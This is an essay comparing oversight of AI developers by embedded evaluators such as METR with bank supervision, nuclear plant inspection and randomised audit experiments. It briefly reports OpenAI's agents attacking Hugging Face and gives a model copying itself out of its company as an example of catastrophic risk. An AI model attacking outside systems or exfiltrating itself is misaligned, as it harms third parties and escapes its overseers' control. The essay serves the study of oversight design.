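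The New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said it had dismissed her solely because of her performance, that she had never worked as an examiner before, and that she had demanded $7 million to settle. It also said that senior staff had taken her concern seriously and escalated it, but that the facts did not support her. According to Truthout, Dudley later told senators that a committee had "fully vetted" the finding and that examiners' views had to be "fact based".

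A trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, according to the Associated Press. ThinkAdvisor describes the dismissal as procedural, so it does not settle whether Segarra was right about Goldman or why she lost her job. She was a new examiner and could well have been wrong about what counts as a policy. After the recordings became public, Goldman reportedly restricted its employees' trading in individual stocks and bonds, but ProPublica does not show that Segarra's finding led to the change.

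Beim testified that the recordings "illustrated in Technicolor" the problems in his report. The stated reason for dismissing her fits his description of a workplace that prized agreement, but it is also a reasonable complaint about an employee who will not accept a collective decision. This makes such cases hard to judge from outside. The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026 are hard to judge for much the same reason, though OpenAI was the company under review, while the New York Fed was reviewing banks.

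### Capture by proximity

Reviewers who work in the same building as the people they review come to understand the pressures on those people and want to stay on good terms with them. They may start to accept the organisation's description of a problem, as SVB's examiners did with the word "operational". This can happen without bribery or bad faith, and the Fed found no evidence of unethical behaviour by SVB's supervisors.

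Supervisors and banks can also have close ties at the senior level. Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed while its staff supervised his bank. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that officials considered removing him after discussing a downgrade but decided against it, partly to avoid revealing confidential supervisory information. Fed directors do not supervise banks, but his seat on the board must still have been awkward.

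*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied banks that state and federal examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The paper linked this partly to state examiners giving more weight to the local economy, and found no support for the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. Distance from local interests may therefore affect examiners' judgment more than job prospects do, though these examiners visited the banks and were not stationed in them.

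Rotating examiners is the usual remedy, but a new team knows less about the bank. The new examination team at SVB needed considerable time to make its first assessments in 2021, while the bank kept growing, and it inherited satisfactory ratings that were awkward to reverse.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Since taking charge of Fed supervision in 2025, Bowman has replaced supervisory leaders, cut staff and told examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than minor procedural faults, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Examiners now contribute to monthly reports that let them take concerns directly to senior supervisors.

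In October 2026, Federal Reserve Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman announced that five regional leaders would take responsibility for supervision across the twelve Reserve Banks. She also wants fewer committees, saying they had given staff "plausible deniability". Examiners will stay in their present locations and keep their current banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The reform therefore mainly changes who makes supervisory decisions.

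Giving one person the decision should help prevent delays like the one at SVB, but Amit Seru, one of the economists behind *Inconsistent Regulators*, argues that the plan doesn't change examiners' incentives. An examiner who acts wrongly faces angry bankers and politicians, while one who waits may see the problem disappear or may have left the role by the time it gets worse. Seru suggests using AI to flag worsening risks, requiring examiners to justify any decision to wait, and having the Fed protect those who make reasonable mistakes. Research on supervisory attention suggests that staff cuts could also undermine the reform.

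AI has already affected examination schedules. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the Fed and another bank regulator paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could prepare for attacks using models like Anthropic's Mythos. According to its sources, examiners were still working with the banks on the issue. The pause may have freed engineers to fix urgent weaknesses, but it also reduced formal checking as the risk rose.

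### Where Anthropic's comparison fails

METR's team at Anthropic resembles a resident examination team in its daily work, but the powers behind the two are very different.

A bank cannot expel its examiners or decide which documents they see, but Anthropic can end METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes this as proof that the arrangement "is not real regulation". That is correct, though Anthropic has not claimed that METR is a government regulator.

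Examiners also have secure public funding. Large banks pay fees toward their supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot cut them off after a bad rating. METR relies mainly on donations. Gyges adds that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab employees. The unwelcome findings METR published in November are hard to reconcile with his claim that it is hopelessly conflicted. But the Beim report described capture at an agency with far better protection against it, and METR has only about 35 employees by Gyges' count. A single New York Fed team could be larger than that, so METR has little room to rotate people.

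The biggest difference is the power to punish. The Fed can lower a bank's rating, restrict its growth or fine it, and the threat of these penalties gives banks a reason to comply with an examiner's private requests. METR has no such agency behind it. Unlike bank examiners, though, it can publish its findings. Except for details that would help an attacker or a competitor, the case for secrecy is also weaker for AI developers, because they have no depositors who might start a run. If METR found six serious weaknesses at Anthropic and the company left them open for 16 months, METR could report that publicly every month, but it could not order Anthropic to fix them.

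## Nuclear plant inspection in the United States

Bank examiners can both advise a bank in private and punish it, but in the US nuclear industry two organisations divide these roles. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies set up and pay for, reviews their plants in confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, has inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down.

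INPO is probably the best evidence that cooperative inspection can work in a dangerous industry, but it has had serious failures. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, managers resisted its criticism for years until the NRC stepped in. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, acid corroded a reactor's lid almost all the way through while both INPO and the NRC were overseeing the plant.

### INPO and the NRC

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unusual because the companies oversee INPO but gave it enough authority to press any one of them to change.

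An INPO review team, which includes staff from other power companies, watches operators and maintenance crews at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. In the 1980s, INPO rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) after each review and presented its findings to the company's chief executive.

INPO cannot fine anyone and keeps its ratings confidential, but a bad rating can still be expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures US plants, asked to see INPO's evaluations as a condition of insurance. The blogger Devanney writes that it would be nearly impossible for a plant outside INPO to get insurance. He thinks much more highly of INPO's inspectors than of the NRC's, because INPO sent experienced plant operators who knew where to look.

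INPO also monitors plants between reviews. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes indicators that let a company compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors work at the plants year-round, with help from regional and headquarters staff. Companies must give the NRC complete and accurate information. Compulsory fees on the industry cover most of the agency's budget. The NRC can fine a company or suspend its license, but according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), it had ordered only one operating plant, Peach Bottom, to shut down in 28 years.

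### Safer plants, and who made them safer

US reactors have run more reliably since INPO began work. In 1980, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2000 the average was below one. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Reliable plants are usually safer, but Davis-Besse had good scores while its reactor was corroding.

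No US commercial reactor has melted down since 1979, in well over 4,000 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Meltdowns are so rare that even this record leaves some doubt about their true rate. If the rate were one per 1,500 reactor-years, the industry would still have about a 7% chance of operating for 4,000 reactor-years without one.

INPO's contribution to the improvement is also hard to determine. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the power companies' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and the NRC's shift to rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Operators also gained decades of experience over the same period, and deregulated electricity markets gave companies a stronger reason to keep their plants running.

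Economists could estimate the effect of bank supervision because similar banks received different amounts of it. Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there is no comparable group of plants that went without peer review.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom, would normally have stayed secret. They are well documented because Zack Pate, INPO's president, described them in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. A senior executive of the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

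In December 1984, INPO's reviewers found that performance at the plant was getting worse. They told the chief executive that many managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected their superiors to undermine them if they tried. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a rating of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the next meeting that Pate sent a special letter about it.

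The NRC was worried too. In June 1986, it fined Philadelphia Electric $200,000 for operators' errors and complained of a "generally complacent attitude". The NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately that November. By then, the company had started two improvement programs, and INPO raised its rating slightly, to a 4.

In late 1986, Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on every shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's management about how the operators behaved, without success, and then reported it to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty.

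Witnesses in the company's internal investigation alleged that essentially every control room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had been warning Philadelphia Electric for 27 months, and its reviewers had rightly blamed weak supervision, which they traced to the company's senior management. But the contractors, not INPO, exposed the sleeping. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Operators could easily behave better when a review team was visiting, but the contractors were there every night and could report the problem elsewhere when management ignored them.

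### How INPO pressed the board

After the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO to form a five-person industry panel to help the plant recover. The company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In August 1987, Pate told the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but he did not expect the improvements to last because the company had not changed how its headquarters managed nuclear plants. INPO was therefore asking for more than it thought the regulator would require.

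The company's chief operating officer rejected this and told Pate that an outside consultant had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day, the consulting firm's president told Pate that the problems originated at headquarters, and that he had clearly said so to the company's top executives weeks earlier.

INPO gave the plant another 5 that September. In October, at the end of a visit to assess the company's management, the chief executive asked the team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised.

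In December, INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation of the sleeping, and the company refused. INPO had no subpoena power. Pate phoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organization had an "inherent right" to the facts. After a long argument, the company let one INPO manager read the material at its headquarters. The manager found about seven inches of interview records and no written analysis. The behavior described in the interviews was worse or more widespread than the company had told INPO.

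Pate then wrote his letter, pointing out that the company had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their jobs but had apparently held nobody at headquarters accountable. He recommended bringing in enough senior people from outside to change the company's culture. He supplied a copy of the letter for every director and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman.

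This was an effective way for an organisation with no legal powers to escalate. INPO normally depends on confidentiality, but Pate gave some of it up to inform the people who could raise the company's costs or keep its plant closed. Austin wrote in his covering letter to the NRC that Pate had raised no new substantive issues, but also that senior management accepted full responsibility.

Zech (1988), then chairman of the NRC, wrote that the plant could not restart without substantial changes at all levels of Philadelphia Electric. By the time the commission voted to allow a restart, in April 1989, the company had a new chief executive. The Los Angeles Times reported that the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million.

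Neither organisation could easily have done this alone. INPO understood the company's management better than the NRC did, but executives had dismissed its criticism for years while the plant was making money. The NRC's order made that criticism much harder to dismiss, because the plant could not reopen until the company dealt with it.

### Davis-Besse: corrosion in plain sight

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of hot, pressurised water. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode ordinary steel. The vessel's lid, called the head, is six inches thick and has a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the head, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the reaction.

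In March 2002, workers discovered that water leaking from cracked nozzles had dissolved a pineapple-sized hole in the head. Only the lining was left at that spot. It was less than a third of an inch thick and had started to bulge and crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped from the reactor, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC's preliminary estimate was that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the head failed.

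The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and the NRC's resident inspectors had seen several signs of it. GAO lists the main ones:

- Leakage. After a repair in 1999, the reactor was still losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons of water a minute from unidentified leaks, compared with a historical level of about 0.06.
- Acid deposits. Staff cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. They had seldom needed to before.
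- Rust. Radiation monitors usually needed a new filter once a month. From 1998, boric acid clogged them hundreds of times, and the filters also collected particles of rust.
- Photographs. In 2000, a company official said he had shown an inspector pictures of rust-colored deposits on the head itself. The inspector did not remember them, but said he would not have considered them significant.

The inspectors did not know that these signs together could mean the reactor head was corroding. The leak was well below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so nobody pursued it very hard. One NRC inspection report treated the rust as a distraction for the plant's staff. The inspector who oversaw work on the head in 2000 had not heard of the NRC's own warnings about acid corrosion.

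The NRC also considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The NRC's regional office was short of staff and was sending people to plants with worse reputations. METR and other evaluators of AI developers could make the same mistake if a company's good record led them to look less closely.

INPO's failure is harder to explain because its reviews are confidential. It probably faced some of the same obstacles. Nobody can inspect the head while the reactor is running, and the plant's records from 2000 wrongly indicated that crews had cleaned it completely. INPO's reviewers had the practical experience that the NRC's inspectors lacked, but this may not have helped. The nuclear industry had been used to boric acid deposits for decades, and FirstEnergy treated cleaning the coolers as routine maintenance. A visiting engineer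 from a similar plant could also have seen it as routine.

### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

In August 2001, after inspections found dangerous nozzle cracks at another plant, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify waiting longer. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned refuelling shutdown the following spring. It sent the NRC five letters arguing that its past inspections showed the plant was safe.

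Those inspections had been poor. The appeals court ruling *United States v. Geisen* (2010) describes how staff drafted the first letter. An engineer wrote that the company had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. A colleague questioned the figure because so much acid was visible on the head, and the engineer changed it to a "majority". When the contractor coordinating the letter asked what that meant, the engineer said 90%. Deposits had in fact kept the camera out of five of the 18 openings used to inspect the head, and had blocked the view from others.

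The drafting process was ordinary, and a reviewer asked a good question, but the result still gave a false picture. The NRC could not easily check it. Its staff looked at the company's photographs and found them too poor to justify a delay, but had no independent record of what the camera had missed.

### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

The NRC's staff were suspicious anyway, because Davis-Besse was one of seven plants of the same design and the other six all had cracks. In November 2001, the staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of the year, and the agency's lawyers raised no objection.

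On 28 November, FirstEnergy offered a compromise. It would shut the reactor down on 16 February, about six weeks after the deadline, and run it slightly cooler until then. NRC staff voted twice on the offer that day. In the first vote, three of them still wanted to issue the order. In the second, they voted only on whether they expected a serious accident before 16 February, and everyone agreed that one was unlikely. The NRC dropped the order.

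The NRC's inspector general, who can criticise the agency but not overrule it, investigated the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). He concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown largely drove the decision. He also found that the staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. The staff took a year to document their reasons. FirstEnergy's president said he had told the NRC that the company would shut the plant down voluntarily if the agency phoned to say it was necessary.

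The commission responded angrily to the inspector general's report. Meserve (2003), writing as NRC chairman in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepted only part of its complaint about documentation. He argued that the staff had put safety first and had correctly judged the risk from nozzle cracks, as the later inspection confirmed. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they had not known about. The inspector general's office told the trade magazine ENR that it stood by the report but had never accused the staff of sacrificing public safety.

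GAO later said it could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had recorded so little about it. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the NRC's risk estimate. The estimate was too low, but it still exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepts.

Meserve was right that the six-week delay did not cause a hole that had been growing for years. But inspections are useful partly because they find unexpected problems, and the staff postponed this one after the company seeking the delay gave them false information.

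### Fines and prosecutions

In 2005, the NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest ever, for violations at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). According to The Engineer's *Nuclear fine*, $5 million of this was for restarting the plant in 2000 without finding and stopping the leak. The remaining $450,000 was for several other violations, including giving the NRC inaccurate information.

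In the criminal case, FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects in return for deferred prosecution. It also admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC, according to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006).

Juries convicted two former employees. David Geisen, an engineering manager, received four months of home confinement, three years of probation and a $7,500 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying*. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer who had written the 95% figure, received three years of probation and a $4,500 fine, according to the NRC (2009). A jury acquitted the contractor who had coordinated the letters. Prosecutors said they lacked the evidence to charge anyone more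 senior, and the NRC disciplined none of its own staff, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

These penalties look like a weak deterrent. The Justice Department said the financial penalty reflected the revenue FirstEnergy earned by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. A company that only has to give back its gains when it is caught can still expect to profit from lying, because it will sometimes get away with it. The two penalties together came to about $33 million, while the two-year shutdown caused by the corrosion cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

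The NRC's power to keep the plant shut probably mattered more than the fines. FirstEnergy had to replace the reactor head and satisfy the agency that it had improved its safety culture before the plant could restart in 2004. The NRC continued extra inspections through 2009 and reviewed 20 assessments of the plant by outside organisations.

### Hostages of each other

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, gives the best-known explanation of INPO's success. After Three Mile Island, each power company realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Companies therefore had a selfish reason to open their plants to one another, share what they learned and put pressure on the worst performers. Rees also thought that INPO needed the NRC's support, because a company that ignored its peers then risked punishment by the regulator.

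Under the Price-Anderson Act, US reactor owners also share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact".

Peach Bottom supports both parts of the explanation. Pate called the operators' behavior an embarrassment to the whole industry, and executives from other companies helped INPO press for change, but this pressure achieved little until the NRC closed the plant. Davis-Besse shows that the explanation leaves out inspectors' ability to interpret what they see. In 2002 the companies still had a stake in one another's safety and the NRC still had its powers, but neither helped an inspector recognize what rust on an air filter meant.

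Shared fate may also be weakening in the nuclear industry itself. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several companies planning to build new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join INPO. At least one, TerraPower, has joined. A startup could still suffer badly from an accident at another company's plant, so that risk alone may not be enough to make a company accept inspection.

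### Do AI developers meet these conditions?

A disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring stricter laws for all AI developers. The attack on Hugging Face has already had effects beyond OpenAI, since it was one reason both OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators more access.

But AI developers compete much more directly than power companies did in INPO's early years. Most power companies then had a local monopoly and could pass most of their costs on to customers, so they gained nothing when another company's plant closed. If a scandal forced OpenAI to withdraw a model, many of its customers could switch to Anthropic or Google the same day. A developer could therefore benefit from a rival's accident, unless it frightened the public away from AI.

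Competition would also make peer review harder. An engineer from one power plant could spend two weeks at another without learning much that would hurt its owner, but a researcher from Google who did the same at OpenAI might learn how to train a better model. This is a good reason to use independent evaluators such as METR instead of rivals' staff, but independent evaluators do not have an industry pushing companies to act on their findings. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act to make them pay for one another's accidents.

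The second condition is further from being met. A nuclear plant needs a federal license, which the NRC can suspend, but US AI developers need no such license to train a model or use it internally. The European Commission can take models off the EU market but may have no authority over their use inside a company, and California has had to go to court to seek changes at OpenAI. If a developer dismissed an evaluator's warnings, the evaluator could write to the board, as Pate did, but could not send a copy to anyone with the power to keep a dangerous model switched off until the company had fixed the problems.

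The insurer's role might be the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy. NEIL made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insurance, and an insurer of AI developers could require outside evaluators' private reports in the same way. This would work only if developers needed the insurance badly enough to agree.

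## Field experiments on inspection and audit

Case studies such as Peach Bottom leave open how much the reviewers changed, because we can't observe what would have happened without INPO. Economists have better evidence on the effects of reviewing organisations for more ordinary problems, such as workplace injuries, pollution and stolen public money. In several countries, they have compared organisations chosen by lottery for review with similar ones that were not chosen. The results are easier to interpret with a simple model of when an organisation will admit to a problem.

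### When disclosure pays

Suppose an organisation finds a defect that no outsider knows about. If it discloses the defect, it pays c for the fix plus any penalty d for disclosing. If it conceals the defect, there is a probability p that someone finds out, in which case it pays c plus a fine F. Otherwise it pays nothing. Concealment therefore costs p(c + F) on average, and an organisation that cares only about money will disclose if c + d is less than p(c + F).

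Let the fix cost $10 million and the fine be $50 million:

| Chance of detection | Penalty for disclosing | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | $10 million | $6 million | Conceal |
| 30% | None | $10 million | $18 million | Disclose |
| 30% | $15 million | $25 million | $18 million | Conceal |

Leniency for disclosure and a real chance of detection depend on each other to work. Even with no penalty for disclosing, the organisation conceals the defect unless the chance of detection is above about 17%. A $15 million penalty for disclosing raises that threshold to about 42%. A bigger fine for concealment can make up for weak detection, but it would have to exceed $90 million at a 10% chance of detection and $990 million at 1%.

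For an AI developer, d includes lawsuits, lost customers and bad press as well as anything a regulator charges. A regulator usually cannot promise leniency on behalf of everyone else. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on what the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office.

The model leaves out the option of fixing the defect secretly. If the organisation could do this for $10 million, it would be cheaper than either choice in the last row, but other companies with the same defect would not hear about it. The model also assumes that the organisation knows about the defect. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only through Hugging Face, so leniency could not have made it report the attack earlier. An inspector who finds defects that the organisation has missed is useful even if the organisation is completely honest.

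### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator should start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if the company doesn't cooperate. They drew the measures as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most often, forms the wide base. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator should move back down.

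The reasoning comes partly from game theory. A regulator and a company deal with each other many times, and both save money if the company complies without a fight. If the regulator cooperates first, retaliates against cheating and then forgives, the company has a reason to keep cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that a regulator with a very severe punishment in reserve would rarely have to use it. Peach Bottom is a rough example of escalation, though there the persuasion and the shutdown order came from different organisations. To guard against regulatory capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see what the regulator sees, join the negotiations and have the right to sue.

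The disclosure model suggests one objection. If the first offence brings only a friendly warning, F is close to zero the first time a company is caught. At a 30% chance of detection, concealing the $10 million defect would then cost $3 million on average, so the company might as well wait to be caught. Ayres and Braithwaite could answer that the next offence will bring a larger penalty. That answer works if the company expects many more encounters and the first defect does little harm. A safer rule would reserve most of the leniency for companies that come forward before anyone catches them.

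Regulators also have to tell real cooperation from feigned cooperation. FirstEnergy answered the NRC's questions about Davis-Besse with five reassuring letters, some of which were false. The most severe sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, deter nobody if officials are afraid to use them, as when the NRC did not issue its shutdown order.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) objects that climbing the enforcement pyramid one step at a time may be wrong where the risk is catastrophic, because the regulator may need to start near the top. For example, a warning letter is a reasonable response to an AI developer's badly kept incident log, but not to a model that is copying itself out of the company.

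### Random safety inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

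The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own injury logs. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress about the study that inspectors often make employers keep better logs, so the number of logged injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. AI developers' incident counts have the same problem. If Anthropic reported more incidents next year, the reason might be that METR's presence had made its staff better at noticing them.

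The improvement lasted at least five years, and Levine found no sign that inspections hurt the firms. About 4.4% of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This is good evidence that inspection can work, but it does not show why. The inspectors may have raised p in the model, putting employers under pressure to fix violations. Employers may also have learned from the inspectors about defects they had missed, or started paying more attention to safety.

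A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found an effect of the same size in a different programme, in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had also allocated some inspections at random. It estimated that each of these inspections prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

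### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their pollution and reports the results to the state regulator. The safeguards appeared strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports.

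But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

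- Choice. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Payment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Back-checks. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
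- Bonus. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the researchers sent engineers to check, 59% of the readings were over the limit. The auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors were inventing numbers that showed compliance without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

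The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the result.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary), though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is consistent with how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly too high. Honest auditing raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the worst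 polluters faced much risk of a severe penalty.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced most of them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so there was no random comparison. They expected the parts to depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks would probably just have enriched the auditors, and back-checks would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

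Some false reporting also continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not show whether the back-checkers would eventually collude with the auditors.

Embedded evaluators of AI developers have adopted part of the Gujarat reform. METR and Transluce take no fees from developers, but the developers still choose them, and no second team routinely repeats a random share of their work. If the four changes in Gujarat depended on one another, removing the fee alone may achieve much less than they did together.

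### More visits or better-chosen visits

In a second experiment with the Gujarat regulator, the same researchers doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator's own inspections were much better targeted. Half the plants got less than one visit a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Using a statistical model, Duflo and colleagues estimated in the 2018 paper that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials did this with poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have helped them further.

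Random inspections did better in California, perhaps because Cal/OSHA selected workplaces at random from dangerous industries. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA, the federal agency, could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the largest benefit. Choosing which workplaces to inspect matters because OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly eight million they cover, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

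Targeting can go wrong if it relies on companies' own reports. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argued that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sent OSHA to many firms that fully complied with the rules and led it to miss dangerous firms that under-reported their injuries.

A reviewer who chose which AI developers to inspect by their number of published incidents would make the same mistake. The most open companies would get the most scrutiny, in effect penalizing them for disclosure. Random checks are a useful supplement because a company cannot avoid them by keeping quiet. They also give the reviewer an unbiased estimate of how common a problem is.

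### Near-certain audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of a near-certain audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction began, Olken told a random selection of villages that government auditors would check their project and read the results aloud at a village meeting. The other villages faced the usual audit risk of about 4%.

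To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, worked out what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared the total with the village's accounts. About 28% of the money was missing in villages without the audit, and about 19% in villages with it. Other analyses of the data gave reductions of 5 to 9 percentage points. Villages that auditors visited only after construction did about as well as those they also visited during the work, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

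Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as incomplete receipts or a badly kept ledger, and seldom proved theft. The p in the disclosure model, which is the chance that a reviewer comes, finds the defect, can prove it and gets someone to act, is therefore much lower than the chance of a visit. If a visit is certain but has only a 10% chance of leading to punishment, the first row of the table applies. Embedded evaluators make the visit certain, but a developer can still affect the other steps by controlling records, interviews and publication.

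Officials also appear to have shifted to a kind of favouritism that the auditors did not check. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken found some evidence against the alternative explanation that relatives were simply more reliable workers. An AI developer whose released models are audited could similarly move risky work to its internal models.

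Olken also tried to get ordinary villagers to monitor the projects. Hundreds of invitations raised attendance at village meetings by about 40% but had little effect on the total amount missing. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on the same experiment and found that villagers' monitoring reduced missing money only in villages without a government audit, perhaps because people in audited villages left the job to the auditors. Staff at an AI company might likewise leave monitoring to evaluators once they are on site, though nobody has tested this.

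### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks checking how the municipality spent federal money. The government publishes the team's report and sends it to prosecutors and the police. By 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

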